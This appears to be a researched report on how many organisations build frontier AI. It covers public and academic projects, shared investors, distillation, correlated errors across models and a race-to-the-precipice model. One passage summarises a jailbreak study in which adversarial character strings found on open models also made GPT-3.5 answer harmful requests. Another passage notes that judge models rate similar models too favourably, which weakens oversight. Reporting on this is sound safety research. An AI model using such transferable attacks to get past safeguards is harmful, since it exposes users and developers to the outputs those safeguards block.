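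The model itself is less accurate than the rough prediction. It allows several teams only if they are exactly tied or want different things, yet Meta and Alibaba have not stopped despite Anthropic's lead, and people keep founding companies with a billion dollars and no product. Three of its assumptions look wrong. Losers don't lose everything, because a larger company may buy the team or license the technology. Followers can make money from cheaper or more adaptable models. The teams also don't agree on who is closest to human-level AI. LeCun thinks language models will never reach it, so from his point of view the leaders' spending is no reason to stay away.

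In the model, a strong rival discourages entry, but Google's strength was Altman's reason for founding OpenAI. The model leaves out this motive because it assumes that a losing team gets nothing, whoever wins. To add it, suppose team B's backers would regard a victory by team A as a loss of L billion dollars. When A is spending $40 billion, each billion that B spends at first lowers A's chance of winning by about 0.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.0067 × L billion dollars to those backers. Without this benefit, B would fall 17 cents short of breaking even on each dollar, so it enters once the loss exceeds about $25 billion, a quarter of the value of the prize. Founders who believe that the wrong winner could become a dictator or cause a catastrophe would put the loss far higher.

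With this change, a leader that others distrust attracts competitors, and may attract more as its lead grows. High costs can still keep them from catching up. If all six start-ups in FutureSearch's comparison remain far behind in the early 2030s, the forecast of a small field will still hold, even though the model was wrong about who would try to compete.

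## Universities, non-profits and public consortia

In September 2026, all ten developers whose models were within a year of the best one were companies. Universities developed most of the field's early methods and still write most of its research papers. Governments have funded large joint AI projects since the 1980s. Some public and non-profit groups also publish their training data and code, which companies rarely do.

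### How companies overtook universities

In 2012 the University of Toronto's AlexNet took about six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far universities had fallen behind since then.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
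| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| Share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Thompson, quoted by MIT Sloan, worried that academics would "get priced out" and said this was already happening. Computing power was the largest expense. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Public computers could not close the gap. Demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research system had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the system could meet only about a fifth of it. US civilian agencies put $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, about as much as Alphabet had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Large training runs also need engineers who can split a model across many chips and handle chip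 failures, and few university groups employ them.

Researchers who wanted to study large models therefore had a good reason to leave universities, and the number of AI professors moving to companies rose eightfold after 2006. In 2025, academia produced only one notable model.

Some professors now work for both a university and a company. Microsoft recruited three AI researchers in March 2026 who kept their posts at the University of Washington, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. These arrangements keep experts in contact with students, but they mean that counting professors overstates how many people study AI independently of the companies.

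### Who writes the research papers

Academics wrote 68.1 per cent of AI papers published in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which leaves out papers whose authors' employers are unknown. Government institutions wrote 12.4 per cent, companies 11.5 per cent and non-profits 4.6 per cent. The yearly total has more than doubled since 2013, to about 258,000.

Most of those papers have little influence, so Stanford HAI also examines the 100 most-cited papers from each year. Academia produced more of them than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024, while industry's total fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That fall exaggerates the companies' retreat, because the six evidently leave out work that companies did jointly with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Companies have also become more secretive, and they get no citations for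 work they keep private. Companies and other developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four.

Universities also publish the most papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 such papers (about 74 per cent of the total) from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 (about 22 per cent) from 163 industrial ones. But Google and Microsoft have the most papers individually, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford.

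Companies could be choosing the problems that academics work on, even if academics write most of the papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI papers with company involvement receive about twice as many citations as those without it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite other papers less.

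Citations don't show why one group follows another. Companies may do better work, or may own the models that everyone has to mention. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) compares 642 papers on subjects that need a lot of computing power, 512 of them academic, with papers on less demanding subjects. The computing-heavy papers cite academic work less, even when academics wrote them. This suggests that academics depend on companies' results most where they can't afford to produce their own. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentrating advanced models in a few companies could reduce competition in research as well as in products.

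Universities and governments have often responded to high costs by sharing them. Their joint projects also provide some experience of how organisations with different interests build AI together.

### The computer consortia of the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute for the project, ICOT, in Tokyo in 1982, and spent more than ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million at the time) over about a decade. Eight computer makers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent ICOT researchers for a few years each. The ministry controlled the money, and ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows.

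By 1992 ICOT had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors and an operating system to run them. Hardly anyone wanted to buy the computers, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. The ministry gave the software away. The project trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, but it had committed to one technique for ten years while the industry adopted others.

American companies responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which began work in Austin, Texas, in 1983. About a dozen firms joined at first, including Control Data, Digital Equipment and Motorola, and membership later reached about 20. IBM did not join. The members owned MCC jointly and spent about $60 million a year on it in the mid-1980s. Each company chose which research programmes to fund, and the funders of a programme had first rights to its results. In 1984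 Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust risk of joint research.

This arrangement let rivals cooperate without agreeing on everything, but it gave them little reason to contribute their best people. MCC's first head, the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, hired many of its researchers from outside the member companies. Members also wanted results they could sell soon, and some left when they didn't get them. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc became a separate company in the mid-1990s, and MCC's board voted to close the consortium in 2000.

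ICOT could hold its members to a plan but was slow to abandon it. Because MCC's members were free to stop paying for its plans, MCC could change them easily but had less power to hold members to them.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a loose collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers, who worked for about a year from May 2021 to build a large language model in public. The company Hugging Face coordinated them, and French public research bodies gave them computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. In July 2022, BigScience released the model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and published its weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

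Working groups made most of the decisions through discussion. The project began with a list of widely spoken languages, and any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. BLOOM therefore covers 46 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Basque but not German, Russian or Japanese, a selection that a company would be unlikely to choose based on market size.

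The project's timing was unlucky. BLOOM's main training run started on 11 March 2022. Eighteen days later DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. As a rough guide, the study implied about 20 tokens for each parameter. BLOOM had about two, since it learned from 366 billion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at

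6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

With D = 20 × N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120 × N². The same compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Companies had made the same mistake. Google's PaLM, announced that April, was trained on far too little text for its size. But Google could correct this in its next model, while BigScience had one grant of computing time and volunteers who were due to go back to their own work.

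BigScience ended as planned in 2022. Some of its organisers went on to start BigCode.

### Ai2 and the OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoids the problem of divided authority because it is a single organisation, with a board, a chief executive and about 200 staff. For most of its history it also had a reliable yearly budget from Paul Allen and later his estate. It used that freedom to publish nearly everything behind its OLMo language models. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of its flagship model family, promised access to the whole development process and a way to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

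Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the OLMo models until the summer of 2026, described them in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as obviously far from the frontier, even when compared only with models of similar size. His judgement is probably closer to the truth, because he had every reason to judge his own work favourably and because a few good benchmark results are easier to get than general ability.

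Ai2 lost much of the OLMo team in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March because he wanted to work on the largest models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of donated money. By May at least ten former staff, including the core of the OLMo team, had joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Ai2 said a small number of people had left and its mission was unchanged.

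Money was part of the reason. Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen provided for. GeekWire's unnamed sources said the foundation was replacing the yearly budget with grants for specific proposals and preferred practical applications to building new general models. The foundation said its strategy was still under development. Ai2 also has a share in a $152 million, five-year project funded by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and a new computing cluster for it started up in spring 2026.

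The institute is still active, but its recent work is spread across several areas. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models. In November it accepted about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits from Google to turn a weather model into a tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Its newest language models are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five of them, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers who want to study how models learn without a large computer.

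### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The two institutes lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus and involves more than ten institutions and about 800 researchers. Their governing body is funding the initiative with about 20 million Swiss francs from 2025 to 2028, in addition to time on the national supercomputer, Alps. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English. The developers excluded websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even where older copies of the pages were available.

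OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres from across Europe, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. The partners divide the work into packages and get most of their computing time from European public supercomputers. Their budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the European Union pays €20.6 million. The project started in February 2025 and released its first official model, Prelude 9B, 22 months later.

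OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* presents the model as a foundation for further research. The model has about nine billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. English, mathematics and computer code make up 80 per cent of the data. The other 20 per cent, about 2 trillion tokens, covers more than 30 other languages and is over five times the size of BLOOM's entire training data. Prelude can't yet hold a conversation or refuse a harmful request, but the consortium promises a further-trained version within weeks. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) notes that researchers can pick an earlier copy of the model and look up what was happening in training at that point, though the data for the final phase is not yet public.

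The rule of thumb for training compute makes it possible to compare the four projects:

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
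| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | December 2026 | 9 billion | about 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |

All four are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Prelude was trained with only 1.4 times as much compute as BLOOM had been more than four years earlier, while training compute at the frontier grew about fivefold a year.

But lack of computing power can't be the whole explanation. Apertus took slightly more training compute than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out a few months later and is far more capable. Kimi K2.5 has a more efficient design, which uses only part of the model for each token, and Moonshot put much more effort into the later stages of training. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to keep improving one product. The Swiss team behind Apertus accepted limits on its training data that most companies don't accept, and its members had other research to do.

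### Public computing programmes

Governments can also give researchers access to computers and let them decide what to build. The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later with other federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which donated computing time and software. Researchers submit proposals, and reviewers decide who gets access.

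By September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. The NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. That money would pay for organising the resource but not for many new chips. Dividing computing power among hundreds of teams suits many small studies, but it leaves no team with enough to train a large model.

Britain has put more of its money into one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. It cost about £225 million, opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. A team with the whole machine to itself could train a model like Apertus in a few months, but many users share it.

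### What public projects add and why they lag

Open training data and code are probably the most useful things these projects provide. A researcher who has only the finished model can see that it gives a wrong answer but often can't tell whether the data, the training method or chance caused it. If the data and earlier copies of the model are also available, the researcher can find when the error appeared and retrain from that point with something changed. Ai2 lists several discoveries outside researchers made with its models, including unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and cases where a model reused human-written text.

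It is less clear how far such discoveries apply to the leading models. If a fault found in OLMo comes from a method that everyone uses, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have it too. If a fault appears only in much larger models, or comes from private training methods, researchers won't find it by studying open models. Ahmed and colleagues argued that public researchers need enough resources to audit companies' models or build alternatives, but don't have to match industry's share of the field. Auditing costs much less than building a rival model, but companies have to grant access.

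Language coverage is another advantage of public projects, although commercial models now handle many languages that BLOOM's volunteers added by hand. These projects still have a reason to include languages such as Romansh, which has too few speakers to be worth much to a company.

Shared projects usually lag because each partner has to agree on the plan, obtain its own funding and wait for its turn on a public computer. Ai2 had a single management and still fell behind, so joint decision-making is only part of the problem. Donors and governments also give fixed amounts for fixed periods, while a company can raise more money as soon as a model sells. Companies can also hire the members of a public team that does excellent work, as Microsoft did.

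### Do they lead or follow?

There is good evidence that public projects follow companies. Prelude closely copies the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and some of its training data comes from a collection that Nvidia assembled. Lambert writes that Ai2's Tülu 3 project of 2024 started from Meta's base model and aimed to beat Meta's own later-stage training, but that Ai2 was then too slow to react to reasoning models. He also thinks fully open methods for this later training are further behind companies than ever and "falling further behind". On this view, public projects mostly reconstruct what companies did a year or two earlier, which is valuable for science but has little effect on the direction of AI.

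The case that these organisations lead depends on their ideas, tests and people. In 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step of language models, and companies adopted it widely. In 2023 a team led from Princeton released SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, and most leading developers competed on it for the next two years. Ai2's Tülu 3 gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a method that rewards a model when a program can confirm that its answer is correct. The method became a standard way to train reasoning models. Ai2 probably wasn't the first to use it, since OpenAI had released a reasoning model two months earlier, but Ai2 published a recipe that others could use. Lambert told Turing Post that he doesn't expect open models ever to catch up with closed ones, but expects them to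 drive the next ten years of AI research.

Universities and non-profits strongly influence how developers build and test models, but they have very little influence on how large the models are or when companies release them. A university can invent a test that reveals a dangerous ability, for example, but the company that owns the model decides whether to run the test and what to do about the result.

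## How independent the organisations are of one another

The ten developers within a year of the frontier in September 2026 did not decide entirely independently how to build and release AI. Several share investors, researchers move between them and bring their methods with them, and models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Some of these ties could help developers agree on safety measures, but they also mean that a fault in one company's model may well exist in its competitors' models.

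### Shared investors

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. It published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud computing. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The FTC's staff call this circular spending. It lowers the investor's risk, because the investor can rent the computers to someone else if the developer fails.

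The sums have since grown, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now back both developers.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27 per cent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 | up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon | up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | 14.7 per cent |
| Google | no known stake | 13.7 per cent |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025, and $10 billion more in November 2026 |

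The two percentages for Anthropic come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) and describe its ownership after its November 2026 share listing. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8 per cent if it converted all its remaining loans into shares.

Nvidia has also invested in xAI and Thinking Machines, so it has put money into every American developer within a year of the frontier except Google and Meta, or four of the six. In China, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot in early 2024 and has also invested in Z.ai. These investments connect three of the four Chinese developers.

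### Influence without votes

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give less control than their size suggests. The shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon therefore can't outvote the founders to make Anthropic release a model or hold one back.

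The ownership stakes probably do little to soften competition either. Suppose Google takes a customer from Anthropic, and this moves $100 of profit from Anthropic to Google. Google bears $13.70 of Anthropic's loss through its 13.7 per cent stake, so it is still $86.30 better off.

Contracts may limit a developer's independence more than shareholdings do. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026), and sales through cloud companies' marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show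 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that must sell more to receive its next payment has a strong reason not to spend three extra months on testing.

Some companies invest in an AI developer, supply it and compete with it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also supplies Anthropic. According to the blog anintent, which cites SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus 1 data centre.

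Partners can also influence the timing of a release and learn what a developer is working on. The FTC found that at least one developer could not offer a new model to its own customers until the model was on its partner's cloud. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, and at least one let engineers work inside the other company's teams. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. The FTC blacked out many details, and its confidential evidence ends in September 2024, so its report is a better guide to what such contracts can contain than to their current terms.

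### Staff, methods and copied answers

Researchers carry knowledge between companies that have no partnership. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines about six months later. Two of Thinking Machines' founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so such moves can be quick.

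SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. If so, Anthropic probably learned more about OpenAI's methods than OpenAI learned about Anthropic's. Employees are not allowed to take trade secrets with them, and xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get them. But researchers still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months of work.

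Companies also copy what others publish. Almost all language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in 2017.

A developer can even learn from a competitor's finished model, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Many open-weight licences allow this, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

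Habits could pass along a chain of models. Thinking Machines' Inkling learned partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling might have picked up some of Claude's habits without any dealings between Thinking Machines and Anthropic.

### What shared failures do to the odds

Suppose five companies' systems each fail on 10 per cent of cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same case is

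0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that in half of all cases the five systems share one common draw, perhaps because they learned the relevant facts from the same web pages. In those cases they all succeed or all fail together. The chance that all five fail becomes

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

They now fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, which is 5,000 times as often, although each system on its own is exactly as reliable as before. For n systems that each fail with probability p and share a draw in a fraction s of cases, the formula is

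P(all fail) = s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ

Adding systems shrinks only the second term. With s at one half, two systems fail together in 5.5 per cent of cases and fifty systems in 5 per cent. More developers therefore provide little extra protection unless the new ones are really different from the existing ones.

The opposite holds when one failure is enough to cause the damage. The chance that at least one of the five systems fails is 41 per cent if they are independent, but only about 25 per cent if they all succeed or fail together half the time. Variety is valuable when one system can catch another's mistake, but five copies of one system are safer than five different systems of the same quality if any one of them could cause a disaster alone.

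### How alike the models are

Language models from different companies are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guesses among them would match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs that were both wrong matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guesses.

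Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the smaller company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Random guessing is a low bar, however, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem, which is that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is

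κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. It is zero for independent models and one at most. They too found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, but they also assumed that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. Researchers who rechecked MMLU, a widely used test that Kim and colleagues relied on, estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of its questions contained errors. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake.

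Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong answers more carefully. They tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models that were both wrong would give the same answer by chance. This test is stricter, but it treats a mistake common to all 38 models as chance agreement.

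Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers, though the correlation was only about −0.2. In groups of five models chosen to differ in this way, the majority answer was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% in equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou conclude that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether a group's models will fail together. They suspect that similar training data, similar designs and distillation cause the shared failures, but they didn't test this.

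Programs written by different AI agents also fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents running models from several companies write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 acceptable versions on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed on 429 of these cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

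Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the program. Those versions also failed together more often than independent versions would have, so correlated failure is not unique to AI. Variety still helped. A single version failed on 387 cases on average, but a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on only 131.

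The evidence on open-ended questions is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions with no single right answer to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, and found that answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared time to a river.

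Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same question will look fairly similar. They found that between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original paper's threshold of 80 per cent similarity. The original paper's own pairs passed two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the result. In the new team's data from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time still compared it to a river. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and they might choose the river nearly as often.

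### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or very similar systems by many institutions, so that they all make the same mistakes. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. It reports that they showed a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would.

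Hiring is the usual example. If every employer screens applications with the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none.

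The main objection is that models can also agree because they are right. Perfect judges would all reject an unsuitable applicant. A second simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports this. In it, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models from five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms did worst when they all used one model, though the applicants they hired fared best, because the strongest candidates had more offers to choose from.

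The objection is weaker against the studies of shared errors, which counted only wrong answers. Faulty answer keys can explain some of those errors, but probably not agreement as high as 60 per cent across 71 models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This exaggerates the models' dependence, because each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who made independent guesses close to 50 per cent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, since both sets of errors would depend mostly on the same outcomes. It is also unclear how far the models' mistakes spread to people.

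Spiro then looked at 179 questions that human forecasters had been answering both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected if they were just learning the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence from the models. Its forecasters were also experienced and much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

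### Common standards and common mistakes

Similar developers should find it easier to adopt the same safety measures. If two models have nearly the same design, a test or training method that works on one will often work on the other. Former colleagues now at different developers can explain a method to each other quickly, and a cloud company that invests in several developers could ask all of them for the same safety tests. Governments can also reach many developers through the few chip makers that supply them. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that a more decentralised market could make it harder to coordinate on safety practices. It also recommends that the US government clarify when competitors may exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law.

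These advantages depend on developers wanting to cooperate, and founders who left a company because they distrusted it may not want to. Similarity might also encourage developers to rush, since in some race models, similar developers release earlier.

Weaknesses spread in the same ways as good methods. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for character strings that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2 per cent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. An attacker could use Vicuna to find weaknesses in OpenAI's models, while a developer with different methods was much better protected.

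A shared standard can lead organisations to make the same mistakes. The programs in the missile experiment failed together partly because their writers, both human and AI, worked from the same ambiguous document. If every developer used one safety test and it missed a dangerous ability, they could all release models with that ability and believe they had been careful. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on which dangers to test for but having several groups design the tests separately.

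Another company's model may not be independent enough to serve as an examiner. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, without giving them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a more capable Meta model as 67 per cent correct. A developer that chooses an outside model to check its own should therefore compare the two models' mistakes first, because models from different companies may still make similar ones.

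## How the number of teams affects safety in a simple race

In September 2026 two developers were within a month of the best model and ten were within a year. It is hard to observe directly whether the number of close competitors affects safety, so researchers study the question with simplified mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an influential model in which more teams usually make a disaster more likely. There are exceptions, and the result depends mainly on the assumptions that precautions slow a team down and that each team chooses its precautions only once.

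### The model

Suppose n teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score in the race is

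score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI matters. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 5, most differences in capability are bigger than 1, so recklessness rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping its precautions.

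A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level.

### When nobody knows any capability

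In the simplest case, teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this was close to the truth, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team in this case is in the same position, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e) × s, so each extra win gains it the difference, e × s. The expected gain from the cut is ε × e × s / μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε / n.

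Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

e × s / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose s = 1 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. The gain from cutting corners is no larger with five teams, but a team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose by making its victory dangerous.

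Only the product of e and n matters in this formula, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. The splits that produced Anthropic and xAI probably raised both e and n, since each added a team whose founders distrusted the company they had left.

### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the equilibrium is

s = c / (e × (n − 1) + 1)

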